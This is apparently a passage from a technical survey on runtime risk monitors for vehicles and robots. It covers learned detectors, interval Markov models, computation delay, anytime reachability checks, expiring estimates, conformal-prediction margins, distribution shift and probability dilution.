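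The classifiers of Bortolussi and colleagues have a similar limitation, because their labels describe a particular model of the system and its controller. A safety value function depends less on the current policy, since it assumes the best available control. Detectors that use a policy's internal features depend on it most. If engineers fine-tune the policy, the same scene may produce different features, and the engineers may have to retrain the detector.

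### Unfamiliar scenes

A network can be confidently wrong about a situation unlike its training data. One response is to treat anything unfamiliar as a possible failure, but a general-purpose robot often encounters new tasks that it can perform. In the second simulated benchmark, one of the distance measures that *SAFE* tested had a ranking score of 0.88 on trained tasks but only 0.53 on new ones. The score of the running-total detector, which learned from both successes and failures, fell from 0.90 to 0.85. The smaller drop is encouraging, but each of the two robots in that benchmark had only one new task per test.

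Measures of unfamiliarity also cannot detect a change that does not affect their inputs. Suppose a network takes speed and distance as inputs and learned from a car that could brake at 5 m/s². If worn brakes reduce this to 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. The network still classifies the car as safe when it is travelling at that speed 30 m from the lorry. The rejection rule may also accept this prediction, because the training data contained many safe examples with the same speed and distance.

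## Choosing a method within the time available

The methods described so far require different knowledge and give different kinds of answer. The table compares them, with times from the examples in earlier sections.

| Method | What engineers need | Work beforehand | Work per decision | Answer | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | A finite model of the system and its sensors | Building the model | 2 ms to over 1 s | Probability or worst-case bound | None for the model itself; too high if it assumes the worst |
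| Precomputed table | The same | 24 hours for two water tanks | Microseconds to a few ms | Probability or bound | Too high with worst-case cells; either way with averages |
| Sampling | A simulator with a probability for every choice | Little | 50 ms to 2 s | Probability | Either way; often zero when failures are rare |
| Reachable sets | Limits on movement and disturbances | None, or hours for a stored tube | 3 to 200 ms | Verdict | Too cautious |
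| Barrier functions | Equations of motion and probabilities | 1 to 15 s | Almost none; up to 6 s to include five readings | Upper bound | Too high |
| Learned predictor | Many labelled examples | 13 hours of labelling for three tanks | Under 1 ms to a few ms | Verdict, score or probability | Either way; worst in unfamiliar states |

These times come from different problems and computers, so they are only a rough guide. They also vary greatly within each family. A set-based check of a lane change took 3 ms, but a more precise check in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) took 64 seconds to cover about three seconds of traffic with six other vehicles.

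Engineers can rule out some methods before considering speed. Sampling is unsuitable if nobody knows how often other drivers brake, and reachable sets are unsuitable for choosing between two plans when neither can be certified.

The fastest monitors do almost all their computation before deployment. In van der Maas and Junges's monitors, each reading moves the monitor from one stored state to another, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches certain states. But building such a monitor requires a full model of the system.

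### Learning a cautious model

Skurka and colleagues ran several kinds of monitor on the same problems, which makes the results easier to compare. Their own method learns a model from simulated runs and then applies exact model checking to it.

The starting point is a hidden Markov model, which consists of a set of states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. In an interval hidden Markov model, a transition probability is a range, such as 0.18 to 0.27, instead of a single number.

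Engineers supply the states and the possible transitions, and the learner finds the ranges. Each one starts almost as wide as possible, for instance from 0.01 to 0.99. Suppose the system visits a state N times and makes a particular transition k times. The learner then updates both ends of the range:

new limit = (n · old limit + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the weight of the old limit, measured in visits, and it grows by N after each update. The learner keeps a larger and a smaller value of n, and uses the smaller one when the new data fall outside the old range, to give those data more weight.

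In the gap example, suppose n is 10 and the gap shrinks on 20 of 100 visits. The lower limit becomes (0.1 + 20)/110 = 0.183 and the upper limit (9.9 + 20)/110 = 0.272. Suppose the gap stays the same on 50 visits and grows on 30, with the same counts at every gap. The three-step risk at gap 2 is then between 0.064 and 0.140. The monitor reports the upper value, 0.140, while the true risk is 0.08.

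Taking the maximum is cautious because an interval model represents every ordinary model whose probabilities fall within its ranges. If the true model is one of them, its risk can't exceed that maximum.

The ranges stay wide for states that the system rarely visits, and more random runs would mostly revisit the common states. Skurka and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest risk for each sequence of readings in a test set. If these risks are far apart, the learner starts new simulations from states the system could have been in at various points in that sequence. It stops when the average difference falls below a chosen threshold. In the gap example, the difference is 0.076, and 1,000 visits to each gap in the same proportions would reduce it to 0.008.

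On a model of two robots with some variables withheld from the learner, these targeted simulations reduced the average distance from the ideal monitor's estimates to 0.047, compared with 0.075 for the same amount of untargeted data. On a small landing model, they reduced it only from 0.014 to 0.012.

The guarantee of caution holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true values with unlimited data, but with finite data the true value can fall outside them. The width of a range shrinks as 1/N, while the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. Suppose the true probability in the gap example is 0.2. After 1,000 visits in a single batch, the range is about 0.01 wide, but the standard error of the frequency is 0.013, so the whole range will be below the true value more than a quarter of the time. The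 monitor would then understate the risk, though only slightly.

### Accuracy and speed on small models

To compare monitors, Skurka and colleagues varied the alarm threshold from 0 to 1 and calculated the fraction of unsafe runs that raised no alarm (missed alarms) and the fraction of safe runs that raised one (false alarms). When each fraction is plotted against the threshold, the area under the curve is its average over all thresholds. The false-alarm area also equals the monitor's average risk estimate for safe runs, and one minus the missed-alarm area equals its average estimate for unsafe runs. The table shows the results for a model of a landing aircraft with 1,170 states.

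| Monitor | Missed-alarm area | False-alarm area | Average risk reported for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.275 |
| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.287 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Conformal neural monitor | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.617 |

Even the ideal monitor has a large missed-alarm area, because the average includes thresholds so high that hardly anything raises an alarm. A good cautious monitor should have a slightly smaller missed-alarm area than the ideal one, and the interval model does. The neural monitor misses far fewer unsafe runs, but only by reporting an average risk of 50% for safe ones. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to the monitor being designed for systems without random behaviour, so the result is weak evidence against neural monitors in general.

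They also compared the interval model with a plain hidden Markov model whose probabilities were the observed frequencies. On a two-robot model with 1,001 states, the plain model's areas were almost identical to the ideal monitor's. The interval model's false-alarm area was higher, at 0.214 compared with 0.170. But the plain model understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, usually slightly. In a model designed with regions the system rarely visits, the plain model's risk estimate was sometimes low when the true risk was high.

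The interval model was also the slowest. These times are for a two-robot model with 2,161 states and sequences of 12 readings.

| Monitor | Training | One estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal neural monitor | 345 s, on a graphics card | 1.6 ms |
| Plain hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval model | 110 s | 20 ms |

Skurka and colleagues did not try to optimize the interval model's speed, and 20 ms is fast enough for many vehicles. But the monitor unrolls the model along the readings, so longer sequences take more time. If the time grew in proportion to the number of readings, 125 readings would take about 200 ms.

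The method did not work on larger models. On the full landing model, which has 21,520 states, it did not finish within the 12-hour limit. Skurka and colleagues report that no method learned a reasonable monitor for the version with 10,760 states, or for the largest model with some variables withheld. They suspect that failures were too rare in these models and that the learner stopped too early.

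The successful tests are also easier than real monitoring, because the simulated system was a finite model and the learner usually had exactly the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld variables in a model of the game snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor understated some risks. The results give good reason to prefer ranges to single numbers when data are scarce, but they do not show that the method would work for a car in traffic.

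### The cost of delay

A vehicle keeps moving while its monitor computes, so at 15 m/s, every 100 ms of computing adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance. A slower, more accurate estimate is worth having only if its accuracy saves more distance than the extra computing time adds.

Suppose one monitor takes 10 ms, but its estimates are so rough that engineers add a 1 m safety margin. Another takes 200 ms and needs a margin of only 0.2 m. The table shows how much each adds to the stopping distance.

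| Speed | Rough monitor | Accurate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.15 + 1 = 1.15 m | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.02 + 1 = 1.02 m | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 m |

The rough monitor is better for the car, and the accurate one is better for a slow delivery robot. The two are equally good at about 4.2 m/s. *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) makes the related point that speed and delay multiply, so driving more slowly compensates for slower computing.

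Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, tested how delay affected a simulated car that a neural network steered from camera images. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed no more than 9% and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each configuration had only 12 runs. The car also received new commands less often as the delay increased, so the delay itself may not explain the whole effect. The sharp drop at around 150 ms would probably come at a different delay for another car or controller.

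If a monitor starts each estimate when it finishes the last one, the car keeps using the old estimate until the new one is ready. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the total delay, from collecting data to replacing the estimate based on it, can be up to twice the computing time. At 15 m/s, a 100 ms calculation could therefore leave the car acting on data it collected 3 m earlier.

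Engineers can partly correct for the calculation delay by predicting where everything will be when the answer is ready, and starting the calculation from there. In the 2023 driving experiments, the fastest laps came from a network trained to give the command that would be right 50 ms later. Predicting further ahead helped only up to a point.

A fair comparison of monitors has to include delay. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) accounts for delay in perception software by comparing the software's latest output with the state of the world at every moment, even if the software is still processing an earlier image. If risk monitors are scored this way, a very accurate estimate of the risk half a second ago may do worse than a rough estimate of the present risk.

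### Reducing the work

Shortening the horizon saves computing time, but the estimate must still cover the whole emergency manoeuvre. In the braking example, slowing from 15 m/s to 10 m/s shortens the necessary horizon from 3.5 seconds to 2.5, which reduces the computing required. The lower speed also reduces the distance travelled during each delay.

Removing a variable usually saves much more computation. On a grid with 100 points per variable, it reduces the number of cells by a factor of 100. To keep the estimate conservative, engineers have to assume the worst value of the missing variable, for example that the road is always wet. A learned model that leaves the variable out without this assumption can underestimate the risk.

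Engineers can also limit processing that takes more computation to the places where it is needed. Weng and Yun's simulated car normally used images at reduced resolution and switched to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light. It ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 when it always used reduced resolution with the same maximum delay. The simulator supplied the locations of the lights, which a real car could get from a map.

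A two-stage monitor applies the same idea to risk. A fast, conservative screen clears obviously safe scenes, and a slower method checks the rest. In the gap example, the screen could clear any gap of 4 or more, because such a gap can't close within three steps. The monitor would then calculate a probability only for gaps of 1 to 3. Gruber and Althoff's series of increasingly detailed movement models works in a similar way. The screen may send some safe scenes to the slower method, but it must never clear a dangerous one, because cleared scenes get no second check.

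Suppose the screen takes 1 ms and clears 95% of scenes, and the second check takes 50 ms. The average time is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 ms, but a scene it flags takes 51 ms. In heavy traffic, the screen might flag six cars at once, and checking them one after another would take 300 ms. Engineers therefore have to plan for the slowest case. For the same reason, the millisecond-scale mean times in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel, are not enough to set a deadline.

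### Stopping early with a valid bound

An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer improves with more time. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) applies this definition to robot planners, which first find a usable path and then shorten it. For a safety monitor, the early answer must also be conservative.

Many calculations do not meet this condition. In the gap example, a monitor that stops after two of the three passes reports a risk of 0.04 at gap 2 instead of 0.08. By contrast, the method of Češka and colleagues repeatedly checks whether the risk is above a threshold, and has a valid upper limit after every check. In the landing example, where the risk is 0.692, the monitor can report that the risk is at most 0.75 after two checks and at most 0.719 after five.

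After N rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/N. This bound is valid even for small N, so sampling can stop early. But the monitor has to decide when to stop based on the time limit. If it stops as soon as the results look good, the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built an interruptible check for a one-tenth-scale racing car:

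1. Divide the next second into ten intervals, and draw a box around every position the car could reach in each one.
2. Check whether any box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car.
3. Estimate how long another pass would take, allowing at least twice the time of the last one. If there isn't enough time, return the latest verdict.
4. Otherwise, halve the intervals, which makes the boxes fit more tightly, and repeat.

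A "safe" verdict is valid after any complete pass, because the boxes always contain every position the model allows. However, the model assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, so the verdict does not cover a sudden swerve. An "unsafe" verdict may mean only that the boxes are still too loose.

The table shows the average number of passes and the percentage of missed deadlines at two driving speeds.

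| Computer | Time allowed | Passes | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, simulated car | 10 ms | 4.0–4.1 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Laptop, simulated car | 25 ms | 5.1 | 2.6–2.8% |
| Embedded computer, real car | 10 ms | 5.1–5.4 | 0.6–1.6% |
| Embedded computer, real car | 25 ms | 7.6–8.7 | 0–0.03% |

On the laptop, allowing two and a half times as much time added only one more pass, because each pass takes about twice as long as the one before. The embedded computer ran more passes partly because the program abandons a pass and starts a finer one as soon as it finds an overlap, and overlaps were common on the real track, which was narrow.

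The program missed deadlines because it has to finish a check before it can give a valid verdict, and its time estimates were sometimes wrong. It also ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run. A real-time operating system would make late verdicts rarer, but engineers would still have to decide what the car should do when a verdict is late.

### When an estimate arrives late

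A monitor must not treat a missing estimate as a low one. Suppose it starts a calculation at gap 3 and reports a risk of 0.008 one step later, when the gap has shrunk to 2. The risk over the next three steps is then 0.08, ten times as high. Without a new reading, the monitor can report a conservative estimate, the highest risk among the gaps the vehicle could have reached, which is also 0.08.

Each result should therefore include the time of its sensor data and an expiry time. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar rule for planned actions. Each group of actions has a "validity lease", and once the lease expires, the system withholds the actions unless it can validate them again. While they are withheld, it uses a feasible fallback.

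The expiry time can follow directly from what the monitor checked. A verified plan with a fail-safe manoeuvre, like those of Pek and Althoff, expires when that manoeuvre has to begin. *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) also ends each path in a checked backup manoeuvre, and tries several possible times for switching to it. Trying later times matters because a safe backup may become available only after the vehicle has gone further along its original path, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out.

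*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) used expiring commands on a real Toyota Corolla. General-purpose AI models steered the car around a cone course at up to 3.5 m/s, and it kept moving while they chose the next command. In an early version, the car moved 2.4 m while a model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. The final version gave the models the age of each image and braked the car when a command expired. But each command lasted at least 5 seconds, long enough to travel 17.5 m at top speed, so expiry would be a poor safeguard near an obstacle. The tests also had a safety driver.

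Braking hard after every late result would be impractical, because if 2.8% of results miss the deadline at 20 checks per second, one is late every 1.8 seconds on average. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives three options for when a planner runs out of time. The car can use the planner's latest partial solution if it passes a safety check, follow the part of the previous plan that is still safe, or take a safe path to a stop. When a risk estimate is late, the car can likewise continue on a plan it has already checked and brake only when that plan is about to expire.

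Emergency braking is not always safe, because a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks paths before using them and brakes conservatively when no path passes, but notes that this response lacks the assurance of a verified path. It is safer to check the stopping manoeuvre while the previous result is still valid, so that the car has it ready if the next result is late.

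## Testing whether the estimates are right

A monitor can meet every deadline and still report the wrong risk. To find out, engineers compare its estimates with the outcomes of runs that played no part in building it:

1. Record many runs with the monitor's alarm disconnected, so that its warnings do not change the outcomes. Set some whole runs aside before training or tuning anything.
2. Replay those runs and compute the estimate at each moment.
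3. Group the estimates by value, for instance 0 to 1%, 1 to 5% and 5 to 20%.
4. In each group, compare the average estimate with the fraction of cases that failed within the horizon.
5. Choose an alarm threshold. Count the failures that came without a warning and the safe runs that set off an alarm, and measure how long before each failure the alarm came.

The comparison in step 4 has to allow for chance. Suppose the monitor in the gap example reports a risk of 0.08 in 600 separate runs. About 48 of those runs should fail, but anything from 35 to 61 failures would be unsurprising. So 55 failures would be compatible with the estimate, while 75 would show that the monitor understates the risk.

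In step 5, an average warning time can be misleading. A car travelling at 15 m/s must respond at least 30 m from a parked lorry, 2 seconds before it would hit the lorry at that speed. If the alarm comes 5 seconds before half the collisions and 1 second before the other half, half the warnings are useless even though the average is 3 seconds. Counting every late alarm as a missed one is better.

### Whole runs

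When a monitor produces ten estimates per second, consecutive estimates are often nearly the same. If engineers pick test moments at random, most will be a tenth of a second away from a moment in the training data, and a neural network can score well just by memorizing the training runs. Engineers can prevent this by holding out whole runs for testing. If the same junctions or runways appear in many runs, they should hold out whole locations too.

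Overlapping estimates also exaggerate the amount of evidence. Suppose a monitor estimates, ten times a second, the risk of a collision in the next 5 seconds. Engineers test it on 100 one-minute runs, ten of which contain a collision. Each collision falls within the horizon of about 50 estimates, so about 500 of the 60,000 estimates count as failures. The relative error in the measured failure rate is about 1/√10, or 32%, because there were only ten collisions. Treating the 500 failures as independent would give an error of about 1/√500, or 4%.

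One solution is to use a single random moment from each run. Another is to keep all the estimates but measure the uncertainty by resampling runs. This involves repeatedly drawing 100 runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the failure rates each time to see how much they vary.

### Risks too small to count

Suppose a monitor estimates the risk of failure at one in a million per run, and 10,000 test runs end safely. If the estimate is right, the probability of that result is 99%. If the true risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, the probability is still 37%.

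By the 3/N rule used earlier for rollouts, confirming with 95% confidence that a risk is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At five minutes each, that is more than 28 years of continuous operation. Engineers can do the runs in simulation, but that tests the monitor against accidents as the simulator models them. They can also test the monitor where it reports higher risks and failures are common enough to count, though a monitor that is accurate for risks of 10% may not be for risks of 0.001%.

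### Turning past errors into a margin

Held-out runs can also correct a monitor. Some of the neural monitors described earlier use conformal prediction to reject doubtful predictions. The same method can turn a forecaster's past errors into a safety margin. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions that involve time. One requires an aircraft to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. Another requires a car that drifts from the centre of its lane to return within five seconds and stay there for five more.

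STL assigns each run a number, called its robustness, that is positive if the run meets the requirement and larger if it does so comfortably. For the aircraft, this is its lowest altitude minus 750 m. With 99 calibration runs and an error target of 5%, the method works as follows:

1. Train a network on other runs to forecast the system's path.
2. For each calibration run, subtract the actual robustness from the forecast robustness. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
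3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the margin C. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
4. During operation, certify the requirement only if the forecast robustness is greater than C.

If C is 40 m and the network forecasts a lowest altitude of 800 m, the forecast robustness is 50 m and the monitor certifies the flight. If the forecast were 780 m, the monitor would not certify the flight.

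The proof starts by sorting the new run's score together with the other 99. If the new run resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no greater than C. Cairoli and colleagues call the required condition exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The proof holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network makes large errors, so C is large and the monitor certifies very little.

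Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 with 5,680 calibration runs. The error was within the margin in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the 95% target, and every flight the monitor certified stayed above 750 m. They also tested two controllers that steer a simulated car around a long bend. With one of them, the error was within the margin in 95 of 100 runs, but the monitor certified one run in which the car then strayed too far from the centre of the lane. These results agree with the theory, although 100 runs are too few to distinguish a 95% rate from a 92% rate.

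The method does not directly produce a probability, so Lindemann and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with different error targets to find the smallest at which the monitor would still certify the run. With 99 calibration runs, that target can't be lower than 1%, because a smaller one would require a rank above 99. Certifying a risk of one in a million would take 999,999 runs, so conformal prediction, like counting failures directly, needs a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

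### What the 5% covers

The guarantee limits the fraction of all runs in which the forecast is too optimistic by more than C. Every certified run that fails is one of these, so at most 5% of all runs can be both certified and unsafe. The failure rate among certified runs can be much higher. If the monitor certifies only one run in ten, half of those could fail. And if only 4% of all runs are unsafe, the monitor could certify every unsafe run and still meet its target.

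*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges from overhead images of traffic whether a safety condition has held for the past 0.4 seconds. The researchers drew the images from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tested the monitor on 567 scenes. Each scene has 88 moments, so the test covers 49,896 moments but only 567 independent cases.

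The monitor met its 10% error target, but an engineer who checked only that target would miss how often it certified unsafe moments as safe. For one condition, which held 96% of the time, this error occurred in about 1.3% of all moments. Since only 4% of moments were unsafe, the monitor wrongly certified 31.9% of them.

The 5% in the earlier example is also an average in three other ways.

- It covers all situations together. If 90% of runs take place in clear weather and 10% in fog, the margin could be large enough in 99% of the clear runs and only 59% of the foggy ones, and the overall rate would still be 95%.
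- It covers all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 99 calibration runs, about one set in 40 gives a margin that is large enough in fewer than 90% of new runs. With 999 runs, the rate rarely differs from 95% by more than about 1.5 percentage points.
- It applies to one forecast per run. A monitor that makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, has a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once.

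Hoxha and colleagues address the last of these by calibrating in two ways. The first uses the error at a single random moment in each run. The second uses the largest error in the whole run, so its guarantee covers every moment of a new run at once. The table shows results for the more accurate of their two designs, using their labels for the conditions.

| Condition | Moments that were safe | Certified, one-moment guarantee | Unsafe moments certified | Certified, whole-run guarantee |
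|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| τ | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| h | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| All three | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With the whole-run guarantee, the monitor never certified an unsafe moment as safe for any condition, but it also certified far fewer of the safe moments. For all three conditions together, it certified almost no moments, so a car that could move only when certified safe would hardly ever move.

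The margin also depends on where in the calculation engineers apply it. Lindemann and colleagues tried giving every future step its own margin, which shows when a violation is likely. Keeping the total error at 5% over 200 steps limits the error at each step to 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Hoxha and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated pedestrian crossing. One design estimates the distance to an obstacle at each step and then takes the smallest, while the other estimates the smallest distance directly. Over the shortest window, the first needed a margin of 0.21 and the second 0.33. Over a window of 17 steps, the margins were 2.25 and 0.56, because the first design must cover the largest of 17 errors.

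### When conditions change

All of this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a component's failure probability as its errors weighted by how often each input occurs, so the probability can change even if the component stays the same. For example, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog misses about 2% overall if 5% of the driving is in fog, and almost 6% in a town where 25% of it is.

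Conformal prediction can allow for a limited change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that engineers know an upper limit ε on the difference between the old conditions and the new. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event has changed. If a margin was large enough in 98% of the old runs and no probability has changed by more than 3 percentage points, it is still large enough in at least 95% of the new ones. With K calibration runs and an error target δ, the rank of the score to use is

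(K + 1) × (1 − δ + ε)

rounded up. With 99 runs, a 5% target and ε = 3%, this is the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. With ε = 5%, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so no finite margin is enough. More data would not help, because a 5% change could consist entirely of failures the calibration runs never contained.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an F-16 whose random variation in altitude increases after calibration, from a standard deviation of 3 feet to 3.5. They use ε = 0.142 for this change. With 2,000 calibration runs and a 20% error target, the ordinary method sets its margin at the 1,601st smallest score and the robust method at the 1,885th. Only the robust margin met the target.

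ε is hard to estimate. For a test with a robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. Engineers who already have 800 runs from the new conditions could simply calibrate the monitor on those. The robust method is more useful if they can bound the change some other way, but it is hard to predict, for example, how different next winter's traffic will be.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small amount of data from the new conditions to reweight the calibration runs. If fog accounts for 10% of the calibration runs but 30% of the new ones, each foggy calibration run counts three times as much. The paper's goal is to learn STL rules from recorded behaviour, but the same weights could adjust a monitor's margin. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from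 the calibration data, since there are no runs to reweight. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes control if the worst-case robustness within the widened margin is negative.

Engineers also need to notice that conditions have changed, usually without knowing the right answers for the new data. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use a detector that flags unfamiliar images. The detector makes mistakes, so they correct for its known error rates. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and has flagged 22% of today's images. If a fraction p is really unfamiliar, then

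0.22 = 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.2. If the network is right about 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, its accuracy today is about 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%.

On five sets of images, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The estimates are good enough to show that a network has become much worse, but an error of 0.1 is larger than most of the risks a safety monitor must measure. The method also needs the network's accuracy on unfamiliar images, which engineers can measure only for the kinds they have already collected.

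### How a worse sensor can lower the risk

A monitor can also go wrong because the uncertainty given for its inputs is inaccurate. Even overstating that uncertainty can be unsafe, because it can lower the computed risk.

Suppose a sensor estimates that an object will pass 10 m to one side, and a collision happens if the true distance is less than 2 m on either side. If the sensor's error is normally distributed, the computed risk is the probability that the true distance is between −2 and 2 m.

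| Standard deviation of the sensor's error | Computed risk | 95% interval for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.00003 | 6.1 to 13.9 m |
| 5 m | 0.047 | 0.2 to 19.8 m |
| 10 m | 0.097 | −9.6 to 29.6 m |
| 50 m | 0.031 | −88 to 108 m |
| 500 m | 0.003 | −970 to 990 m |

At first, more uncertainty raises the computed risk, because the distribution spreads out far enough to reach the object. Once the standard deviation passes about 10 m, the distribution is so wide that less and less of it falls in the 4 m where a collision happens. With the worst sensor, the computed risk is 0.3%, less than a tenth of the risk at a standard deviation of 5 m.

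Satellite operators have to decide whether to move a satellite when another object is due to pass close by. Their tracking errors are often hundreds of metres, while satellites are only metres across. The calculated probability of a collision can fall as this uncertainty grows, an effect they call probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that aerospace researchers had known about the effect for about 15 years. Some had proposed alternative scores that never fall as uncertainty grows, but had not explained why the ordinary probability was wrong.

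Balch and colleagues agree that the calculation is correct but object to what it represents. If a faulty thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a larger push makes a collision less likely because it changes the satellite's path. A larger tracking error changes only what the operator can tell about the path, so it doesn't make two satellites on course to collide any safer.

They also prove the false confidence theorem. Whatever the true value of a quantity, there is some false statement about it that the analysis will almost certainly give a high probability. The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. Any ordinary probability distribution assigns little probability to that interval, so it assigns a high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it.

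The theorem alone is not very alarming, because people don't usually care about a tiny interval around an unknown number. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check, case by case, whether the affected statements matter. They matter in collision avoidance because the interval is the space in which two objects collide, which is tiny compared with the tracking error.

The obvious remedy is to set the alarm threshold very low. A NASA group that monitors close approaches treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would detect two objects heading straight for each other, which depends on the ratio of the tracking error to the objects' combined radius.

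| Tracking error ÷ combined radius | Highest risk the formula can give | Head-on collisions detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 0.125% | 64.8% |
| Over 33.74 | Under 0.044% | None |

The fraction of collisions missed is the threshold divided by the highest possible risk. When the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius of the two objects, that is 0.044%/0.50%, or 8.8%. For a combined radius of 5 m, the alarm cannot sound until the tracking error is below about 170 m, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. A lower threshold would help in this case, but tracking error differs between encounters, so each would need its own threshold.

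Statisticians disagree about whether these probabilities are meaningful. Bayesians think a probability can describe what an observer knows about a fixed fact, so they see it as natural to assign one to a collision that is already either certain or impossible. Balch and colleagues conclude that the theorem favours the frequentists, who reserve probabilities for random events.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose objects pass at distances spread evenly over many kilometres. When the worst sensor in the example reads 10 m, about 0.3% of cases end in a collision, as computed, so the risk estimate is calibrated. But even when that sensor reads zero, the computed risk is only 0.3%. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 1% would never warn and would miss every collision. Like the monitor in the first section that always reports 0.0866, it is calibrated but does not distinguish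 dangerous cases from safe ones.

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each object and acting whenever the regions overlap. In the example with the sensor, this means sounding an alarm if the 95% interval includes any distance between −2 and 2 m. The alarm then sounds for every sensor in the table except the best one. If a collision is coming, the interval contains the true distance 95% of the time, so the alarm sounds at least that often, however poor the sensor is. But this method also produces many more false alarms, because the worst sensor would trigger an alarm for any object it estimates will pass within about 980 m.

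### Dilution in a crowded corridor

Serfling and colleagues looked for the same effect in their crowd planner, which allows for errors in both the robot's position and the predicted positions of pedestrians. In simulation, a small robot travelled 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide, through crowds of three densities. The planner looked two seconds ahead and updated its plan 20 times a second.

The researchers deliberately made each source of uncertainty too large or too small and ran every combination at least 100 times. The table shows the results for the densest crowd. A close approach is when the robot's centre comes within 0.8 m of a pedestrian's, which the researchers counted as a collision.

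| Pedestrian uncertainty | Position uncertainty | Runs that reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk | Close approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.82% |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.31% |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.06% |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.83% |

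When Serfling and colleagues overstated only the pedestrian uncertainty, the robot became slow and cautious. When they also overstated the position uncertainty, the predicted risk fell by half, the robot sped up, and the share of runs that reached the goal dropped by 28 percentage points. They attribute this to probability dilution, and the fall in predicted risk fits that explanation well.

Some of the damage may also come from how the researchers inflated the position uncertainty. They increased the motion noise assumed by the robot's localization software, which can make the position estimate less accurate, especially in a corridor without landmarks. The effect also depended on the crowd. In the sparsest crowd, overstating both uncertainties gave the lowest rate of close approaches of the four combinations, and 98% of runs reached the goal.

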